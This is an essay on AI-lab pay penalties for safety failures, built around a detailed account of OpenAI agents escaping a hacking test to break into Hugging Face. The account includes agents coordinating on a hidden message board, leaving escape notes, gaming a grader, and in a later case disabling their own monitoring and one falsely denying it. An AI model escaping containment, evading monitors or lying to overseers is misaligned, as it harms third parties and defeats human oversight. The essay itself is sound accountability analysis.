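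The rule has drawbacks. Anthropic changed its policy so often in 2026 that its staff might have had three models in progress under three different texts. A safety team could also have to keep following an old requirement after finding it useless. The safety committee should therefore be able to apply the new text to a model in progress if it records, before seeing that model's test results, why the change doesn't weaken protection. Anthropic could have asked for this exception in May 2025, but it would have had to persuade its directors that staff with access to the weights were not a threat worth guarding against.

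SB 53 would not fill the gap, because it gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework. A company could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later.

None of this stops a company from weakening its promises for models it hasn't started. Anthropic's version 3.0 would pass every test here for anything begun after February 2026. A pay plan could slow such changes by applying a weaker text only to models begun at least six months after its publication, which would give staff, investors and governments time to object. Kaplan would reply that six months is a long time to be bound by a rule that competitors ignore, and that is a reasonable objection. But the directors who would approve the delay are the same people who would otherwise approve the weaker text, so they could shorten the delay in an emergency if they were willing to sign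 a statement of the reason.

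## Would the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion have cost anyone pay?

As far as anyone knows, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet caused harm by reinterpreting or rewriting their rules. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models caused damage. While the company was testing how well they could hack, hundreds of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

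The intrusion meets the serious-incident trigger, by OpenAI's admission. It is much less clear whether OpenAI broke a written promise, and the company doesn't appear to have announced that anyone lost pay.

### Nine days to find the culprit

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's staff connected that activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

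Detection therefore took nine days from the first break-in. That delay hardly matters to a pay plan with a seven-year look-back period, but it gave the agents plenty of time to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, take full control of at least one, and copy four private code repositories and some internal data. They also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

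Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published what the clean-up cost. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that experts estimated OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power for its own investigation.

### The warnings in May, June and July

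OpenAI's staff had noticed agents breaking the rules of their test environment well before the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
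| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service and an outage had followed | Staff took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The 27 June decision came two weeks before the break-in, and the agents got out again one day after the restart on 7 July. OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July but treated the problem as a set of security flaws, and nobody in charge seems to have asked why the agents were working together.

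On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, that staff had found monitoring disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena later in August.

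The letter alone would be weak evidence, because its warnings came largely from unnamed people who had spoken to Reuters. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, partly confirmed them. It described the notes, and OpenAI acknowledged in a post the same day that its monitors of agents' reasoning had not run on these tests. OpenAI called this a gap in coverage, which is different from somebody disconnecting a monitor.

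OpenAI's main explanation was that the models had taken unintended actions while trying to solve a test. It had switched off some protections to measure the models' full ability. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that led the intrusion. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and gave METR and Redwood Research access to records of the agents' behaviour. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred".

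### Harm, broken promises and ignored warnings

A pay committee would have to answer three questions separately:

| Question | Answer on the public evidence | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model cause serious harm or act outside its operators' control? | Yes | Serious-incident: met |
| Did OpenAI break a written commitment? | Possibly | Missing-safeguard: arguable |
| Did anyone fail to act on a known warning? | Yes | None of the five |

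It is debatable whether the harm was serious. The draft clause requires damage that the victim could not put right quickly and cheaply. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself and replaced at least some of the stolen passwords within days, but it can't undo the copying of private code.

The committee doesn't have to settle that, because the clause also applies when a model acts outside its operators' control. Nobody was directing the agents for those nine days, and OpenAI wrote that they had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company might reply that it never lost control as defined in its own governance framework, since it could shut the models down once it knew what they were doing. But that ability was little use before the company knew it needed to act.

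The missing-safeguard trigger is harder to apply. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI measures dangerous abilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Turning off the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part in the intrusion, therefore followed the framework. But OpenAI had rated Sol High for hacking, which requires security controls during development. OpenAI's controls failed, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were missing, and the framework makes it hard to tell how strong they had to be. A critique from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that nobody could judge a level of security from principles like the framework's.

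The rule disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex, on misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", may have applied too. OpenAI's argument that the rule covers only models able to work unsupervised for long periods is weaker for Sol. OpenAI's own post of 21 July cited a British government evaluation as showing that models such as Sol could increasingly sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. OpenAI could still answer that a test is not a deployment. It was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, and a reasonable reader could take "deployment" to mean that kind of use. Whether the trigger was met is therefore arguable, and California's lawsuit may produce better evidence.

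None of the clauses covers the ignored warnings. A committee would consider them when deciding how much pay to take under the serious-incident clause, but they could not justify a penalty if the agents had done no harm. A clause covering them might apply if "a responsible person learns that a model has evaded its restrictions and, within 24 hours, neither stops the run nor obtains written approval to continue from someone outside the test team".

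The 27 June decision would probably meet that clause, because OpenAI has admitted it and has not mentioned any senior approval. The committee shouldn't have to prove that stopping the test would have prevented the intrusion. Stopping it might not have, since OpenAI stopped and repaired the system on 5 July and the agents were out again three days later.

### Who designed, guarded and paid for the tests?

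OpenAI has not named the people involved, but its report describes their jobs well enough to compare them.

The evaluation designers chose ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among these 198. The designers also let some agents reason for far longer than any customer's model can. METR and Redwood found that most of the agents' effort went into convincing the automatic grader that they had earned their answers honestly. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised the agents' scores.

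The designers can fairly argue that a hacking test has to be hard and that they relied on other people to keep the agents contained. That defence would be much weaker if they had left out an instruction to stay inside the test environment, but OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

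Infrastructure and security staff built that environment and answered the alerts. The agents got through by using previously unknown flaws, which excuses the staff well for the first escape but less well for the second. The person on call on 27 June made the worst documented decision, but may have had little guidance. Since the incident, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the old rules were unclear. The team that saw the rule-breaking in late May could be the most or the least to blame. If they reported it and somebody senior did nothing, they should keep their pay.

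The question of responsibility extends to executives because monitoring costs money. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its largest training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors, and it found that the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Whoever decided which work to monitor is probably more responsible than the engineer who was on call. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee must give safety work enough resources, so the inquiry should reach at least that level.

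No public evidence shows that an executive received the May or June warnings. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand the significance of the message board. A committee would need to know who told them what, and who approved the restart on 7 July.

### A promise to halt at "Critical"

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical hacking rating for Astra, a different model still in development. For a Critical rating, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

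This is the clearest stop instruction in the framework, and OpenAI did slow down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August the company disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

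OpenAI presented this as the framework working. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Forlini noted that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI called the engineering work costly, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should build tools to coordinate such slowdowns.

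Critics thought the pause was too narrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that it covered only some training, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* found the timing odd, because OpenAI was rewriting a framework whose team it had reportedly dissolved in July. OpenAI disputes that the team is gone.

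The dates also make the two-week pause poor evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about Critical models. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as though it had ended. If so, it began by 4 August, before the company had concluded anything about Astra's rating. On 1 September OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, and it was a sensible response to that intrusion. The pause on non-compliant Astra work from 7 August is better evidence that OpenAI kept the promise.

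Whether that was enough depends on the words "halt" and "specified". A company that continues some Astra training has not halted development in the ordinary sense. But the duty lasts only until the company has specified its standards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standards, put them fully into practice or let an outsider check them before work resumes. If the controls that OpenAI listed on 7 August were the required standards, it could have ended the halt on the day it began without breaking the rule. If OpenAI was still writing the standards, the Astra work that continued in the meantime broke the rule. Its post of 18 August slightly supports the second reading, because the company wrote that it had defined the stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the intrusion.

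The missing-safeguard trigger is *arguable* for this period. The date OpenAI adopted its Critical standards and a log of every Astra run after 6 August would probably settle the question. Even if the log showed a breach, a committee should give OpenAI's decision-makers substantial credit for the work they did stop.

The release itself does not meet the trigger. OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it decided that they did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But the card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not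 prove reliability. Both are reasons to doubt the decision, but nobody has identified a required protection that was missing.

The unreleased model that led the intrusion may have reached the Critical level before Astra did. One definition of that level is carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents finding unknown flaws and attacking "hardened production environments" without human direction, which sounds very similar. OpenAI could reply that hundreds of agents had pooled their work, so the intrusion doesn't show what one copy can do. OpenAI has not published a rating for the model. It stopped all work on the model within five days of discovering its link to the intrusion, so the rating matters mostly for the weeks before the intrusion, when OpenAI was still training and testing the model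 under weaker controls.

OpenAI also wrote in the framework in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite only after Astra might have reached that level. This broke no commitment because the sentence was a forecast, though someone writing a pay clause might be tempted to use it as a trigger.

### Medicare and other incidents

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of many. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

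Whether the Medicare breach met the serious-incident trigger is arguable until a pay committee sees OpenAI's own records. It did not meet the late-disclosure trigger, because OpenAI is not known to have promised Australia notice of such a breach. The delay of roughly three months is still the worst part of the episode. Either OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the breach until September, or someone knew in June and chose not to tell a government that an AI agent had been inside its health system. An incident clause should therefore set a deadline for notifying victims, counted from the day anyone at the company learns of the breach.

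In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whether this meets the serious-incident trigger is arguable, since the agents were in a sense following instructions. The false-statement trigger covers only people, so it would not apply to the agent's denial, but it would apply to a manager who passed that denial on to the board without checking it.

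Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems before release. Given Anthropic's admission, one could at least argue that the serious-incident trigger was met. But if staff had pointed a model at a real company by mistake, the model may have done what they asked, and whoever set up the test would be at fault. By August Anthropic was saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

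METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If every such incident met the trigger, the clause would soon amount to a penalty for running agents at all. The board's discretion helps, but the clause also needs a minimum threshold. An agent that briefly reaches a blocked website shouldn't put a bonus at risk unless someone knew about it and let it continue.

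### Would pay penalties have kept OpenAI quiet?

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the intrusion itself, because Hugging Face had already announced it and, according to the attorneys general, reported it to the FBI. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. Outside researchers later published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity, which the AI Incident Database dates to 25 September.

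Pay penalties would have threatened the part of the account that covers staff decisions. Outsiders can reconstruct what an agent did on the internet, but not why an on-call engineer let a test continue in June. Reuters had some of this from insiders in July, but OpenAI's report supplied the dates and the admission that staff had judged a stop unnecessary. A pay committee would use those facts. If the people whose bonuses were at risk had also controlled the report, they would have had a strong reason to leave them out.

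The report already looks cautious. In it, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post that day said "should have". The difference would matter a lot in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had hired outside lawyers for the investigation. METR and Redwood could have filled some gaps, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the company's response to the outage on 5 July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it.

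Companies therefore withhold information even when no one's pay is at risk. Subpoenas, lawsuits and a possible share listing already gave OpenAI's lawyers plenty of reasons for caution, so pay penalties would probably make the company only slightly more reluctant to disclose. They would make individual employees much more reluctant, because employees don't pay the company's fines but would lose their own bonuses.

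The lighter penalty suggested for people who report their own lapses, as Anthropic did, should also cover anyone who is candid during an investigation. An engineer who logged the 27 June alert and explained the decision truthfully might lose nothing, while a manager who deleted the log could lose all their unvested pay. Staff who raised concerns need firmer protection. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI take no action against whistleblowers, and a board that docked the pay of someone who had also spoken to Reuters would have trouble proving that the penalty was unrelated.

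The most helpful change would be to take the investigation away from the people who might lose money. METR wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. For a pay decision, those experts would also need on-call logs, restart approvals and monitoring budgets, which would show who knew what while revealing little about the models.

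## Who would have paid, and how much?

Even an inquiry with access to every log can take only the pay that a responsible person has. This table lists each verdict with the best public evidence, the role that made the decision, and whether a pay-penalty plan copied from British banks could have applied to that role.

| Episode | Trigger | Verdict | Best evidence | Who decided | Could a pay plan reach them? |
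|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Missed-approval | Met | Sworn testimony, reported admission | An unnamed person at Microsoft | Yes, but only Microsoft's plan |
| Claim that reviewers had approved three GPT-4 features, 2022 | False-statement | Arguable | Sources | OpenAI's chief executive | No |
| Unmet 20% compute pledge, 2023–24 | Resource pledge (proposed) | Arguable | Named and anonymous sources | Whoever allocated OpenAI's chips | Yes, unless it was the chief executive |
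| Anthropic's tests three days late, by 2024 | Missing-safeguard | Met | Admission | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-4o tested in about a week, 2024 | Missing-safeguard | Not met | Anonymous sources | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Only a delegate |
| No fine-tuned tests of o1 and o3-mini, 2024–25 | Missing-safeguard | Arguable | Anonymous sources | The same | Only a delegate |
| First Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Late-disclosure | Arguable | Documents | Google DeepMind's release council or an executive above it | Yes, if it covers more than Alphabet's executive officers |
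| xAI's framework, due May 2025 | Late-disclosure | Met | Documents | Unknown, so Elon Musk by default | Only if Musk lets it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | Missing-safeguard | Arguable | Documents | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Only a delegate |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Serious-incident | Met | Admission | On-call staff, test designers, whoever limited the monitoring | Yes, except the chief executive |
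| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | Serious-incident | Arguable | Named sources | Unknown | Unknown |

Four verdicts are "met", but it would be hard to tie any of them to an executive's bonus. Microsoft has not said who ordered the India test. Musk has the most say over his own pay. Anthropic's lapse lasted three days, and OpenAI's best-documented mistake before the Hugging Face intrusion was advice from on-call staff.

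### What the leaders had to lose

Sam Altman is the hardest of the chief executives to penalise, because he takes almost nothing from OpenAI. Its non-profit reported paying him about $76,000 for 2023. He told a Senate committee that year that he had no equity in the company, and according to Moneywise he attributes this to its non-profit origins. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still explaining his lack of equity in October 2026. A plan copied from British banks would exempt lower earners, so on these figures it wouldn't cover him.

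At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's Senate answer because Altman had not disclosed an indirect interest in OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice reports. That dispute doesn't meet the false-statement trigger, which covers only statements about whether the company is keeping its commitments.

Altman's wealth is in personal investments that OpenAI's pay committee didn't award and can't cancel. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects a share listing to bring closer scrutiny of his large portfolio and its possible conflicts with OpenAI's business.

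Some investors expect OpenAI's chief executive to get shares eventually. The company's latest purchase of staff shares valued it at $852 billion, so a 1% grant would be worth about $8.5 billion, and the board could write safety triggers into it from the start. But the grant would also give him a much stronger incentive to launch quickly, and a $10 million penalty would take about 0.12% of it. A chief executive with both the grant and a penalty clause might not be more careful than one with neither.

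By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed in court that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. He also holds part of Altman's family fund. No public account describes him taking any of the decisions in the table, so although he has the most to lose of anyone at OpenAI, he is not an obvious candidate for a penalty.

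If OpenAI did want such a clause, it might not need outside investors to agree, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company after its restructuring. The foundation therefore has the power to demand penalties, but it also has a large stake whose value depends on OpenAI doing well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts that stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

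Microsoft has come closest to setting a pay penalty for a safety failure. After its security breaches, it made cybersecurity count for one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus from July 2024. Satya Nadella's reduced bonus that year cost him about $5 million, roughly 6% of his total pay. The India test came before this arrangement, and a skipped review of an AI model isn't clearly a cybersecurity matter. The executive who ran Bing at the time left in 2024. No public account shows that he ordered the test, but if an inquiry found that he had, malus would be useless, since departing staff normally forfeit unvested shares anyway. Microsoft could only try to recover pay he had already received.

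At Alphabet, the annual pay figure is a poor guide to how much a board could take away. Stanciuc puts the 2025 pay of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at $10.9 million, most of it for his personal security. Another measure required by the SEC, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock, puts it at $213.9 million. A malus clause could cancel that stock, but Alphabet's compulsory recovery policy could not, because it applies to accounting errors. Alphabet doesn't normally report the pay of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so outsiders might never learn whether a late model card had reduced it.

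Musk has by far the most unvested pay. Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, it gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, tied to the company's market value and to goals that include a colony on Mars. The shares could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he met every goal, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). At that value, cancelling one share in a thousand would cost him at least $650 million. The directors who would have to cancel them answer to Musk, who holds supervoting shares. A clause would also need to cover what companies did before SpaceX bought them, because xAI missed its own deadline about nine months before it became part of SpaceX.

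### Anthropic's seven equal founders

Anthropic has disclosed more about its founders' pay than any other private AI company. Each of the seven holds about 1.4% of the company. In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculates that each stake is worth $13.7 billion to $14.4 billion at $58.90 a share, the price in the last private funding round. Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned $654,167 in salary in 2025. In 2026 each received about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The units start to pay out once the company lists its shares, and only while the holder stays.

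If Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion, those 2026 awards would be worth about $505 million to each of them, and Dario Amodei's whole stake would be worth about $28.4 billion. If the board canceled all his 2026 awards, he would keep more than 98% of that stake. He and the other founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge isn't legally binding, but if he kept it, charities would bear most of the cost of any penalty.

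The Amodeis are the only co-founders whom Anthropic counts as executive officers. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is not an executive officer, although Anthropic made him its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The holder of that post approves Risk Reports alongside the chief executive. If Kaplan still holds that post, a clause limited to executive officers would cover the chief executive but not Kaplan, the approver whose job is safety.

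The founders also have considerable power over the people who might penalise them. Each has one vote in the company that will hold their controlling share. The trust elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A safety clause would put the pay of those same founders and employees at risk. Outside shareholders would struggle to step in because, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an investor must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year to sue over the trust agreement. Sharma, who advises the OECD on AI risk, wants "clear consequences for unauthorized overrides", but doesn't say whether these should affect pay.

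### Faster vesting and earlier sales

Most AI staff receive much of their pay in shares, so a pay penalty could take more from OpenAI's employees than from its chief executive. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires*.

Technology companies usually make recruits wait a year before any shares vest, a period called a cliff. *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI shortened its own cliff between those dates. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the December change would let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived.

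Removing the vesting cliff has only a small effect on a safety penalty. Suppose a recruit gets $4.8 million in shares that vest monthly over four years, and the company dismisses her after five months. She keeps $500,000 that she would have lost under either cliff, but the board can still cancel the other $4.3 million.

Share sales matter more, because they turn shares into money that an employee can spend. OpenAI has allowed three large ones:

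| Sale | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank bought; $10 million limit each; units issued more than two years earlier |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | More than 600 sellers; $30 million limit each; shares held for at least two years |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | OpenAI bought the shares itself |

Fortune (2024) gives the terms of the 2024 sale, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* gives those of the 2025 sale. About 75 people each sold the full $30 million in 2025, so roughly an eighth of the sellers received a third of the money. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

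The two-year wait worked as a rough form of deferral, because if a breach came to light within two years of an award, the employee would probably still hold the shares, even if they had vested. A stock market listing would normally replace that wait with a few months in which insiders can't sell. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. A listing would require OpenAI to have a policy for recovering pay after accounting errors, but it would also make it easier for staff to sell before anyone discovered a safety failure.

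The August 2026 purchase came within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion. Current and former employees could sell, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. OpenAI could have kept the few people under review out of the sale without accusing them of anything, much as British banks freeze vesting during an investigation. It has not disclosed whether it did.

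### Was the evidence in time?

Outsiders rarely know when a board learned of a breach, so the lags below end when the matter became public or the company acknowledged it, though the board may have known sooner. The last column assumes that the responsible person received a grant on the day of the event and that it vests in 48 equal monthly installments.

| Episode | The lag ends when... | Detection lag | Shortest look-back that covers it | Grant still unvested |
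|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | OpenAI publishes its disputed reading | None | One year | 100% |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's staff make the link | 9 days | One year | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Google publishes the card | 22 days at most | One year | 100% |
| xAI's own deadline | The Midas Project notices | Under 3 weeks | One year | 100% |
| o3-mini's missing tests | The *Financial Times* reports them | About 10 weeks | One year | 96% |
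| Medicare breach | Australia's government learns of it | About 3 months | One year | 94% |
| 20% compute pledge | Kahn reports the shortfall | About 10 months | One year | 79% |
| Anthropic's late tests | Anthropic discloses them | 13 months at most | Four years, perhaps one | At least 73% |
| India test | Daniel Kokotajlo describes it | About 19 months | Four years | 60% |
| Three GPT-4 features | An extract from Hagey's book appears | About 27 months | Four years | 44% |
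| India test | Microsoft confirms the model was GPT-4 | About 41 months | Four years | 15% |

The 22 days for Gemini overstate the lag, because anyone could see on launch day that there was no model card. The lags were long for the missed approval and the alleged false statement, which happened inside the companies and were easier to hide than a broken deadline for a public document.

A four-year look-back period covers every lag in the table, but the table can't show that a seven-year period is unnecessary, because it contains only breaches that somebody found. If an executive misled a board in 2021 and nobody has noticed yet, the case is missing from the table, and a seven-year period would help with such cases. The average lag for all breaches must be longer than the average for these.

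A breach also has to be proved after it is found. The complaint about o3-mini surfaced within weeks but is still arguable 20 months later, so a one-year period would have run out with the question unsettled. For the India test, a one-year period would have ended in about November 2023, seven months before Kokotajlo spoke. A four-year period would have ended in about November 2026, some seven months after the *New Yorker* article that prompted Microsoft's reported admission. That might be enough time for an inquiry if the board started at once and nobody fought it.

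Counting the four years from the award gives slightly more time. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a bonus covering the India test would have been awarded around September 2023, and the four years would end around September 2027. It would be simpler to pause the four-year period when the board opens an inquiry, much as the bank rules allow extra time for senior managers under investigation.

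### Three ways to share out a $2 million penalty

How much each person loses depends heavily on the rule for dividing the penalty. The example follows the outline of the Hugging Face intrusion, but all of its pay figures and conversations are invented.

An on-call engineer sees a security alert from a hacking test and advises that the test can continue. She reports to a team lead, who reports to the head of security. In April, the head of security had asked the company to monitor such tests, but his boss, the research vice-president, refused because monitoring would have added 20% to computing costs. Two weeks after the alert, the agents break into another company. The chief executive draws only a salary, as Altman does.

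The board decides to take $2 million. It could take the money from the person who decided, from the chain of managers above the engineer in proportion to their variable pay, or from the division's shared pool, which cuts everyone's variable pay by the same percentage. There are two columns for "the person who decided" because the phrase has two possible meanings.

| Invented role | Variable pay | Decider: the engineer | Decider: the vice-president | Managers above the engineer | Shared pool |
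|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $16,000 |
| Team lead | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Head of security | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Research vice-president | $6,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $240,000 |
| 198 other staff | $39,600,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,584,000 |
| Chief executive | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
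| **Total taken** | | **$400,000** | **$2,000,000** | **$2,000,000** | **$2,000,000** |

If the inquiry stops at the alert, the engineer loses everything she has at stake and the company still falls $1.6 million short. The vice-president, who saved the computing costs, keeps all $6 million. Stopping at the alert is the most likely mistake, because the engineer's advice is in a timestamped log and the refusal may have been only a remark in a meeting.

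If the board charges the managers above the engineer, she pays nothing and the vice-president pays most of the total, but the head of security loses $600,000 even though he asked for the monitoring. If the board exempts anyone who objected in writing beforehand, the team lead pays about $286,000 and the vice-president about $1.7 million. That looks like the fairest result in the table, except that the team lead may have had no say.

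Under the shared pool, 198 people who had nothing to do with the breach pay 79% of the money, at $8,000 each, and the vice-president pays 12%. The board doesn't have to find out who was responsible, which helps when nobody will say. I expect the pool to discourage reporting, since an employee who reveals a breach would cost every colleague $8,000 and they would all know who had reported it. Some people hope instead that colleagues who share a penalty will watch each other more carefully.

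A pool limited to senior leaders avoids most of this, and Microsoft's security-linked bonuses roughly resemble such a pool. Anthropic's seven founders would fit one naturally because the company pays them all the same. If the board docked only Dario Amodei's pay over a bad approval, the founders' pay would no longer be equal. If it docked all seven, Chris Olah, who leads research into how models work internally, would lose pay for a decision that the policy assigns to two other people.

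### What California lets a company take back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, where employers can't easily recover pay. The state's Labor Code bars an employer from collecting "any part of wages theretofore paid" to an employee, and earned bonuses count as wages. An employee can't waive that protection in advance. Federal law probably overrides it when Rule 10D-1 requires recovery, but no federal rule would require recovery under a voluntary safety clause.

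| Kind of pay | Can the company take it? | What the employee must have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus not yet awarded | Yes, if the amount is at the board's discretion | A plan that promises no fixed sum |
| Unvested shares | Probably | An award agreement that makes the triggers a condition of vesting |
| Vested shares | Uncertain | A right to cancel or buy back the shares, written into the original award |
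| Money from shares already sold | Uncertain, and the company may have to sue | A promise to repay |
| Cash bonus already paid | Mostly not | Terms under which the bonus is only an advance until the look-back period ends |

Unvested shares are the safest target for a penalty because the employee hasn't earned them yet. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and resigned before they vested, and California's Supreme Court let the company keep them. A safety penalty would instead take shares from someone who stayed, so the agreement would need to spell out the triggers, because a vague one such as "misconduct as determined by the board" would invite a lawsuit.

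The law on vested shares is less settled. In 1999 a federal appeals court let IBM try to recover more than $900,000 in stock-option gains from a former employee who had joined a competitor, partly because the court didn't regard options as wages. California's state courts read "wages" broadly and might disagree.

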